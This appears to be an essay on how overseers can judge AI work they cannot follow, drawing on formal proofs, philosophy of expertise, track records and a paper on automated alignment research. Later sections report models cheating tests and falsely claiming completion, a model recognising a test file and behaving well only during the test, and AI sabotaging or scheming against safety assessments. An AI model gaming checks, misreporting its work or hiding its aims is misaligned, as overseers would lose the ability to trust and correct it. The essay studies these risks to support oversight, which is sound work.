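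*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that con-leche checked the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and that an older checker took about 28 minutes. Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version with only about 76,000 lines. A day later, Rubinstein reported that six checkers had accepted it.

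The computer-checked proof was certain within a day, although nobody had read it. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival proof without AI, a 900-page draft in ordinary mathematical prose. It was still in doubt on 24 November, when mathematicians were working through it, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

### What people still had to read

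The checkers could not tell whether the theorem they accepted was what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People had to judge that, and they had very little to read. Mathlib's definition is a single line, which in ordinary notation claims that for every complex number $s$,

$$\text{if } \zeta(s)=0,\quad s \notin \{-2,-4,-6,\dots\} \quad\text{and}\quad s \neq 1, \quad\text{then } \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

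Even one line takes some expertise to understand. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives the zeta function a value at 1, where it mathematically has none. The definition excludes that point with the condition $s \neq 1$, which would look unnecessary to a reader who didn't know this. The line also relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement the year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have tailored the statement to suit the proof.

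Xena's blog post for mathematicians, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem in Lean. Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. The post gives a short Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this version is false.

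That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. Suppose someone restricts the theorem to positive numbers but types $c^0$ instead of $c^n$. The right-hand side is now always 1 and the left-hand side is at least 2, so they are never equal. Lean would accept a very short proof, and someone who didn't read the statement might think it proved Fermat's last theorem.

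Other theorems have much longer statements. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the list. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence that the definitions don't leave out a group, since leaving one out would make the theorem false, but it is no evidence against definitions that let in groups that don't belong.

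Some formal proofs prove a different theorem from the main result of the paper they come with. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. It soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code. But the Xena post reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

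Specialists also worry about the pace. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the idea of putting all of mathematics into formal language but warn that doing it badly will probably cause lasting damage. One obvious danger is a library of definitions that nobody has vetted, because any mistake in them would affect every later theorem that used them.

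### "Simon says"

Philosophers began arguing about proofs that nobody had read in the 1970s. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent over a thousand hours confirming that none of these arrangements could occur in the smallest map needing more than four colours, which means no such map exists.

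The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians count as a proof. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read and check it. Nobody could check the computer's work this way, so belief in the theorem depended partly on an experiment with a machine. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius named Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that relying on a computer had the same form, and that the important difference was that people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

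Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, and isn't part of what makes it one. On this view, Appel and Haken used a new way of checking, but the concept of proof stayed the same. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in the same year that traditional proofs also contain calculations, and that people trust these calculations partly because experience has shown the methods to be reliable. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups supports their argument. It runs to thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, so anyone who relies on it trusts other people's checking.

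Tymoczko was right that confidence in such theorems depends partly on evidence about machines. But that evidence is now stronger than the evidence for many long human proofs, which may have been checked by only a couple of referees. In 2005 Georges Gonthier had a proof assistant check the whole four-colour proof, including the parts that people had previously checked by hand.

Lean also separates finding a proof from checking it, which are combined in Simon. In the Riemann case, Claude helped to find the proof and other programs checked it. Mathematicians would have been in the Martians' position if they had taken Claude's word for the result. Instead they read one line and relied on several checkers that would have rejected a bad proof from any source. Nobody understood why the proof worked, so this wasn't comprehension-based oversight, but the mathematicians didn't have to trust the AI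 either. Even if the capability-gap argument is right that people can't follow an AI's reasoning in such a case, they can still have excellent grounds for accepting the AI's conclusion.

### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth. People also wanted to understand it. They want to understand the Riemann hypothesis too, which nearly every expert already believed. Williams quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two old ones.

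Knowing that the theorem is true is enough for some purposes. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books about what follows from the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now use those results without understanding Alpöge's proof. But anyone who wants to adapt the proof's methods to another problem has to know how they work.

That understanding is coming slowly. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, but doesn't fully prove any of them. The 76,000-line version suggests that much of the original length was avoidable, so the obstacle to understanding may be a lack of time and good explanations rather than an absolute limit on what humans can grasp, though it is too early to be sure.

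Computer scientists have started to test for understanding separately. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, says that AI lets people produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. For the 2027 conference, every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* says that the talk should last 20 to 30 minutes, the author must be visible, and an AI may not give it. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

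The organisers want authors who can answer questions and will stand behind their work. This resembles the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which requires a person who understands a system and accepts responsibility for it. But a good talk doesn't show that a theorem is true, and a true theorem could fail this test because none of its authors can explain it. The test may also measure the wrong thing. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a blog post that supports several of the changes, raises the concern that judging papers by video will hurt non-native English speakers.

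### What a correct theorem meant for encryption

A theorem can be correct while its practical meaning remains unclear. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published its AI's results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result was a new quantum attack, and people needed to know whether it broke ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards from the US standards agency NIST.

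Anthropic had given the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, and their assessment appeared on the day of publication as CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. The reason lies in what the theorem leaves open. For lattices built from a fixed number of components of size $n$, the running time is $n^{O(\log n)}$, which allows any constant $c$ in

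$$n^{c \log_2 n} = 2^{c(\log_2 n)^2}.$$

Both standards use $n = 256$, so $\log_2 n = 8$ and the attack would take about $2^{64c}$ operations. If $c$ were 1, that would be $2^{64}$, which large computer clusters can manage if the operations are ordinary ones. If $c$ were 16, it would be $2^{1024}$, which no computer could ever finish. The theorem is true in either case. CIRG estimated that attacking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations. Stronger versions add components rather than enlarging them, and the number of operations the attack needs rises steeply with the number of components.

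When little more than the paper's title was public, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all", though the attack seemed impractical. According to Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson added after reading the paper that its effect might depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce the overhead of extra components. An expert could correct a first impression quickly because the details were available to read.

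The cryptographers had advantages that a typical overseer might lack. Anthropic gave them two weeks, and they already had a precise idea of what it means to break a standard. They also used AI models to estimate the computing resources the attack would need, so their judgement wasn't entirely independent of AI. Their judgement wasn't final either, because CIRG expects the attack to improve, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, thinks the implications will take weeks or months to work out. By 3 December NIST (2026) had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. CIRG advised people to keep moving to those standards but urged NIST to approve more alternatives based on different mathematics. That advice involves a trade-off between efficiency and the risk of a future discovery, which no theorem settles.

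On 5 December Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, reported separate weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies had told the US government but are not publishing their methods, for the good reason that attackers could use the details. Outsiders therefore can't assess these weaknesses as CIRG assessed the lattice attack, and have to rely on the companies and the officials they informed.

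### Decisions without a formal statement

For part of its maintenance schedule, the grid company could write its safety rules in the proof assistant Lean and require the AI to prove that every schedule obeys them. The engineer wouldn't have to read the proofs, but she would have to read the rules carefully. Suppose one rule is that every substation in service must keep at least one supply line. A schedule could satisfy it by taking the substation out of service, and the town would lose power.

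Her rules would be harder to get right than a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had agreed for over a century on what the hypothesis meant, and experts had vetted the formal version before anyone had a proof. A formal definition of a safe electricity grid would be long and new, more like the 10,000 lines behind the Hodge conjecture. An AI looking for the cheapest schedule that obeys the rules would also tend to find loopholes in them.

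Even good rules apply to a model of the grid, which may be wrong. Software proofs have the same limitation. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a formal proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, assuming the processor works correctly. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that lets one program read data that should be private to another. A proof about software can't rule out a flaw like that. Similarly, a proof that the grid has enough capacity for the forecast peak is little help if the winter is colder than forecast.

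With a proof assistant, the engineer could stop checking for clashes and spend more time on the trade-off between cost and blackout risk, which no formal rule settles. How much this helps depends on how much of the decision the company can formalise. It could formalise most of the maintenance calendar. If it asked an AI where to build its next power station, Lean could check the load calculations and the budget, but people would still have to judge nearly everything they disagreed about.

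## Can results and track record stand in for judging the reasoning?

A company that can't write down what makes a good site for a power station can still check how the AI's earlier decisions turned out. People choose surgeons and plumbers this way, usually without following their reasoning. An overseer who did the same would be trusting the AI instead of judging its decisions on their merits, but she would have evidence for that trust. Two ancient Greek philosophers disagreed about whether someone without the expert's knowledge can get such evidence.

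### The doctor and the dinner guest

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates doubts that people can tell who knows a subject without knowing it themselves. With that ability, they could hand every task to someone who understood it, and a city run this way would make no mistakes. But only someone who knows medicine can tell a doctor from a pretender, because doing so requires judging whether what the person says and does about health and disease is right.

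Socrates' claim is close to the first premise of the capability-gap argument, and it is convincing about judging a doctor's words and treatments directly. But he doesn't consider judging the doctor by what happens to the patients.

Aristotle's *Politics* considers this argument as an objection to letting ordinary citizens elect officials and hold them to account. Aristotle replies that educated amateurs can judge an art as well as its practitioners do, and that a crowd may collectively know more than any one expert. His most relevant reply here is that the maker isn't always the best judge of the product. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a ship's pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

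Aristotle's examples show that people can judge some things they couldn't have made by using them, but use doesn't reveal every flaw. The guest can't taste the bacteria that will make them ill tomorrow, and the resident won't learn whether the house can survive an earthquake until one happens.

Medicine falls between the two arguments. A patient knows better than anyone whether the pain has gone, but not whether the treatment removed it. Most colds clear up by themselves, so a quack who treated only colds would have an excellent record. To learn much from the recoveries, the patient would have to compare them with the outcomes of similar people who had a different treatment or none.

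### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that even scientists have to rely on people whose reasons they don't have. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, some of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Hardwig thought people can gain knowledge from experts this way, but he called a layperson's reliance on them blind.

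Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons may still have good reasons to think that the expert has them. Goldman imagines a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well they answer each other;
- whether other experts agree with them;
- assessments by people qualified to judge experts, including degrees and licences;
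- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Most of this evidence is weaker when the expert is an AI. Goldman admits that a novice usually can't assess the experts' arguments directly. The novice may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other has no answers, which is some sign of greater knowledge. A quick, smooth reply is a much weaker sign, because a practised debater can give one without knowing more. Language models reply fluently about almost everything, even when they are wrong. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), showing people a model's step-by-step reasoning can encourage them to see it as superior and defer to it. Overseers have even more reason for caution if developers trained the system to win approval.

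*Agreement* is useful only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru. Suppose that two AI systems, X and Y, both approve a schedule. Their approval should multiply the odds that the schedule is safe by

$$\frac{P(X \text{ approves} \mid \text{safe})}{P(X \text{ approves} \mid \text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(Y \text{ approves} \mid X \text{ approves, safe})}{P(Y \text{ approves} \mid X \text{ approves, unsafe})}.$$

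If system X approves 90% of safe schedules and 10% of unsafe ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a schedule is safe by 9. Approval from five such systems with independent errors would multiply the odds by $9^5$, or 59,049. But if the other four always copied X, the figure would still be 9. Goldman points out that a second system, Y, can add no evidence even if it isn't a perfect copy of X. Y's agreement leaves the odds unchanged whenever Y is as likely to agree with X's mistakes as with X's correct answers.

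Today's AI systems are somewhere in between. They learn from much of the same text, and companies train some of them on the outputs of others, which comes fairly close to following a guru. Suppose Y approves 95% of the safe schedules that X approved, but also 60% of the unsafe ones. Y's approval then multiplies the odds that a schedule is safe by only about 1.6. The engineer would probably learn more from a program that simulates power flow through the grid, because it is less likely to share the language models' mistakes.

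Licences and degrees work because qualified people have examined the expert and approved. If an AI is superhuman, no human examiner is qualified in the same way. Examiners can set it problems with known answers or check whether its predictions come true, but both methods just build a track record. We can also conclude less from an AI's good exam result than from a person's, since models that tie on benchmarks can differ widely on real work, as Epoch AI found.

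Evidence about interests remains useful. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The engineer can ask who built the scheduler and who profits from its advice. It is harder to find out whether the AI has picked up aims of its own in training, because there are no payments or friendships to look into.

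Track record is the kind of evidence that holds up best when people can't follow an AI's reasoning. Goldman notes that ordinary people today can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone who is there that day will be able to see whether one happens. If somebody keeps making such predictions correctly, a novice can infer that they have special knowledge without acquiring any of it. The eclipse example doesn't depend on the predictor being human. The inference is stronger when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right drug from tens of thousands, because a lucky guess is then unlikely. Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence, although jurors, for example, can rarely obtain those of expert witnesses.

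### Machines that are reliable but opaque

Scientists rely on computer simulations with far too many steps for anyone to follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this practice with a theory they call *computational reliabilism*. It holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky cup from a bad one, makes it likely that the next cup will be good too.

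Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements, agreement between differently built models, the history of successes and failures with similar methods, and expert judgment about whether the assumptions and results are reasonable. To compare differently built models, one team simulated a flu-like epidemic in Italy with two of them, one representing individual people and the other representing whole populations and the travel between them. The predicted timing of the epidemic's peak was closely matched. In the second model, 5% to 10% more of the population was affected, which the team traced to that model's cruder assumptions about who meets whom.

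This evidence must also come from a reliable source. Durán and Formanek accept that a researcher who relies on a test needs reasons to trust it, and admit that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. Trust in a microscope raises the same problem, so it is hardly a special objection to AI.

Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that reliability is more than a track record. The paper's example is a program that two computer scientists built in 2016 to identify criminals by their faces. The program correctly sorted about 95% of some 1,850 identity photographs, but Durán says that no level of accuracy would justify believing that someone is a criminal because of their face.

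The conclusion is right, but the example doesn't show that results are poor evidence in general, because this score measured the wrong thing. The "criminals" in the photographs were convicted or wanted people, some of whom may have been innocent. They also made up about 40% of the collection. If only 100 people in a town of 10,000 were criminals, a program that was right about 95% of each group would correctly identify 95 criminals and wrongly accuse 495 other people. A track record is evidence only about the outcome that was recorded, in cases similar to those in the record.

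### Forecasts that every storm tests

AI hurricane forecasting has about as good a track record as an overseer could want. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the US National Hurricane Center ranks a Google DeepMind model among its best tools. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

Forecasters can judge the model by its results without working out why it predicts that a storm will turn north. The center issues a new forecast every six hours while a storm lasts, with predicted positions up to five days ahead, and the storm's actual path is known by the end of those five days. Rival models forecast the same storms, so an easy season doesn't favour one of them. The grid company can't make this comparison, because it can carry out only one schedule each year and never learns how another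 would have done.

The meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the DeepMind model with the center's own official forecasts in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). Up to 6 September this season, the model was better at predicting storms' paths, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and about as good at predicting their strength. The forecasters can consult the model before they issue a forecast, so they would have predicted paths better on average by repeating its predictions.

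### Should an overseer overrule a better judge?

Some philosophers would expect this result. They defend *preemption*, the view that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons instead of being weighed along with them. Someone who mixes their own less reliable judgement with the authority's will usually do worse than if they had deferred to the authority.

Suppose an AI gets 95 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. An engineer overrules it eight times, correcting three of its five mistakes but reversing five correct decisions, which lowers the total to 93. Overruling the AI helps only if she is right more than half the times she does it, which is difficult when the AI makes so few mistakes.

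Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks preemption is more dangerous with AI than with human experts. An impressive record may lead users to assume that the AI has already considered everything they know. It also shows fewer signs of doubt than a person would. And a doctor who abandons their own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no basis left for noticing an error. Lange proposes that users defer to a proven system by default, but hold back in four situations:

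- the question is outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has information that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Lange describes this as weighing the AI's answer together with one's own reasons, but it looks more like preemption with exceptions. The exceptions are sensible, and an overseer can often apply them without following the AI's reasoning. If the engineer hears that a factory will open in May beside a line the AI plans to switch off, she only has to establish that the AI lacked this information.

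Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI can be an *epistemic authority*, meaning a source that people should defer to because it is in a much better position to know. Majszak and Sartori's *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026) says that it can, and that an AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. *Experts or Authorities* (2024) argues that AI systems lack the understanding that expertise requires, but that a person who has learned to use an AI well can form an expert team with it. An overseer may not need to settle this, since people rely on thermometers without thinking of them as authorities.

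An objection from medicine matters more in practice. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that AI offers accurate correlations but doctors also need to know causes, so they should treat AI as a tool and not an authority. For example, in 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a program that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true because doctors had given the asthma patients intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, some patients with asthma would probably have died. An excellent record of predicting outcomes under people's existing decisions therefore doesn't show that an AI would make good decisions itself.

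An AI's good record doesn't make it accountable for its mistakes. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, points out that philosophers usually take scientists' dependence on one another to require trust, which is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. If the engineer approves a schedule because of the AI's record, she or her company will have to answer for the result.

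### What 3,000 successes establish

Suppose an AI has made 3,000 decisions without a failure. If each one fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of such a run is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

The record is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, a run this good would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't establish that. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit for any long run without failures.

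A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the same assurance to about 4,700. Even with none, the time it takes to collect the evidence depends on how often the AI makes the decision:

| Decision | Time without a failure needed to rule out a rate above 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Hourly demand forecast | 4 months |
| Daily demand forecast | 8 years |
| Weekly change to the maintenance schedule | 58 years |
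| Yearly maintenance schedule | 2,995 years |

Thirty good yearly schedules in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, or almost one bad schedule per decade. The shorter times are also optimistic, because successive hours aren't independent. An AI that handles one hour of a mild afternoon will probably handle the next, and 3,000 mild hours are little evidence of how it would handle a blizzard.

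Companies could collect evidence faster by sharing it. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2025) simulated a community whose members gradually learned to defer to the most accurate among them. Pooling information about reputations strengthened the effect. If 500 grid companies used the same scheduler, they would have 3,000 yearly schedules to learn from in six years. But one cold winter could expose the same flaw in a hundred neighbouring grids at once, so the schedules wouldn't be 3,000 independent trials either.

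### 270 million miles and one closed road

Driverless cars build up evidence much faster. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Injury crashes happen often enough for this to be strong evidence, and people can count them without understanding the software.

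The same miles provide much less evidence about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Even if no one had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the calculation above would not rule out a rate as high as 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate.

An average can also hide a weakness in unusual conditions. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It kept running on city streets, where it was giving more than half a million rides a week. At that volume, a fault affecting 0.1% of rides would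 occur about 500 times a week.

Construction closures make up a tiny part of 270 million miles, so the cars could be much safer than people overall but worse at handling closures. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes the same problem in medicine. An AI may diagnose more accurately than doctors across the whole population but less accurately for a local community or for patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison. When an overseer has a particular decision to make, the most relevant cases are those most like it, but there are usually fewer of them.

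The pause is also an example of oversight by results working well. The mistakes were visible and came to light before anyone was hurt, and officials could take the cars off the freeways without having to know why the software had gone wrong.

### When the next case is different

A record gathered in one set of conditions may not apply in another. Hatherley gives the example of a celebrity who announces that they have a rare disease. Many more people then ask for tests, and a diagnostic program that learned from earlier patients may do worse with the new ones. Developers can update the program, but an update may change its behaviour in ways users don't expect. Two patients with identical symptoms might get different diagnoses before and after the update, and the later diagnosis isn't necessarily better. In one experiment Hatherley cites, teams of people and AI performed markedly worse after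 an update because the users had learned when to trust the old version.

A predecessor's good record is some evidence that a new version is reliable, just as training with a good surgeon is some evidence of a student's skill. But Epoch AI tested one version of Claude Fable in October 2026 and its successor in November. At that pace, the grid scheduler's developer could replace it several times before anyone knew how its first yearly schedule had turned out.

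The statistics are also reliable only if the AI doesn't choose when to fail. A con artist may repay ten small loans to persuade the lender to make a large one, then keep the money. Similarly, if an AI had harmful aims and could tell which decisions were important, a long record of good behaviour on minor decisions would be poor evidence of how it would act on major ones.

Track record can stand in for judging the reasoning when decisions are frequent, their results are prompt and visible, and the next case resembles the earlier ones. Forecasts of hurricane paths meet these conditions. Choosing where to bury nuclear waste fails all of them, as would Yudkowsky's pivotal act. A country chooses a waste site once or twice, the waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, a leak may go unnoticed underground, and digging the waste up again would be extremely difficult.

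Overseers can sometimes improve the evidence by counting near misses, which are more common than accidents, or by trying a plan on a small scale first. The grid company could let the AI schedule maintenance for half of its districts, chosen at random, and keep using its own old method in the others. After a few years, the company would have a fair idea of which method causes fewer ordinary power cuts, but it would still know very little about how the AI's schedules would perform in a once-in-fifty-years storm.

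## When does work that looks right to the judge stop being right?

Where results come too late or too rarely to build up a track record, an overseer has to judge the work by how good it looks to her. She can nearly always form an opinion, however clever the AI is. A grid engineer who reads an AI's plan for a once-in-fifty-years storm, for example, will find it convincing or unconvincing. This suggests that the capability-gap argument would be better if it claimed that past some point people's verdicts on a superhuman AI's decisions stop depending on whether the decisions are right, rather than that no human can judge those decisions.

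This version avoids the main weaknesses of the original, which treats judging a decision as if it required the ability to produce one and depends on concepts that no human could grasp. It assumes that the overseer misses certain kinds of error and that something pushes the AI's work towards them. Training can push it that way, because developers who reward an AI for work that reviewers approve train out only the faults that reviewers notice.

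*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, develops the argument for a case that matters a great deal to AI companies, the plan to have AI agents do alignment research. This is the work of making AI systems safe and faithful to their intended aims. Under the plan, each generation of AI helps researchers study the next. People and agents combine their findings into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of how likely it is that the next system is *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimated likelihood is low enough, the company deploys the system and uses it to work on its successor.

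An AI that was already scheming could sabotage this research, but Bowkis and colleagues describe a scenario in which no agent has a hidden plan. The company still releases a dangerous system, because the assessment contains mistakes that neither the agents nor the reviewers noticed.

### Fuzzy tasks and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A *fuzzy* task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, so competent judges may disagree.

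Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can tell at a glance whether a photograph shows a bus, even though nobody can state the exact criteria. A fuzzy task is *hard to supervise* when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers and taking a vote can reduce random mistakes, but if the reviewers share a blind spot, it only increases confidence in the same wrong verdict.

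Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They all knew that sound needs air and ripples need water, so consulting more of them would only have confirmed the error. They changed their minds only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science mostly progresses this way, by testing ideas and discarding the failures, even though individual judgement is often poor.

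They don't think alignment research can count on the same correction. The decisive test of a safety assessment is to release the system where it could do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers can't run that test safely, so they study proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the proxies reveal. That judgment is fuzzy, and researchers might discover a mistake in it only after the release.

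### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect more of these from AI.

They call one of them *optimisation pressure*. Scientists want their colleagues' approval too, but nobody has adjusted their brains over many thousands of trials to get it. Suppose the grid company retrained its scheduler every time the engineer sent back a plan. She might always catch clashes between repair crews but never notice when a plan relied on an optimistic weather forecast. After a few years the scheduler would have stopped producing clashes, but it would still rely on optimistic forecasts, perhaps more often, since they make a plan look cheaper.

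An AI may also make *alien mistakes*, which don't resemble human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that designs a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name and behave well just during the test. A human researcher would probably not do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. But unfamiliar mistakes can also be obvious. In its failed pilot experiment for Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra made a blunder that a competent employee would be unlikely to make but could easily spot.

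The *volume* of AI research is another problem, because reviewers may have to hurry and because a larger body of evidence can contain more hidden connections. Those connections matter when the findings are *correlated*, as they will be if the agents run on the same underlying network and make the same assumption. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each method would wrongly clear a dangerous system 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would clear a dangerous system would be

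$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001,$$

or about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that an assumption behind all ten papers is false, and that in this case every one of them would clear a dangerous system. The chance of a unanimous mistake is then at least 5%, roughly 500,000 times higher. A reviewer could check each paper, find that each had reported its own uncertainty correctly, and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

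Finally, a solution to the alignment problem might rest on *arguments that humans can't evaluate*, because the concepts are alien or because the AI has learned to recognise patterns across vast amounts of data. This is the original capability-gap argument, and the only one of the five reasons that requires the AI to be far more capable than its reviewers. The others could apply to an AI that is no better at research than they are, so these problems could start well before AI becomes superhuman.

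Bowkis and colleagues point to early signs in current models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be better. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that they are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news, but it concerns cheating that somebody could detect, while the repaired argument is about errors that evaluators miss.

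### What approval is worth

Approval can become much less informative even if the reviewer works exactly as carefully as before. Suppose she accepts 95% of sound work and only 5% of flawed work, but 10% of what she receives is sound. The proportion of accepted work that is sound is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.68.$$

So nearly a third of the work she accepts is flawed, even though she is a good judge. Now suppose that training for her approval doesn't change the quality of the work but makes flawed work more convincing, so that she accepts 40% of the flawed work. Then only 21% of the work she accepts is sound.

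| Case | Sound work accepted, per 1,000 submissions | Flawed work accepted | Share of accepted work that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| Flawed work becomes more convincing | 95 | 360 | 21% |
| Harder problems, so only 2% of work is sound | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Flawed work becomes more convincing, but 47% of work is sound | 447 | 212 | 68% |

The second case looks like a success to the company. The acceptance rate has risen from 14% to 45.5%, and the reviewer is happier with the AI than ever. To discover the problem, someone would have to check a sample of the accepted work by a better method. That is possible if the reviewer had ten minutes per item and an expert could find the truth in a week. On a hard-to-supervise task, there may be no better method.

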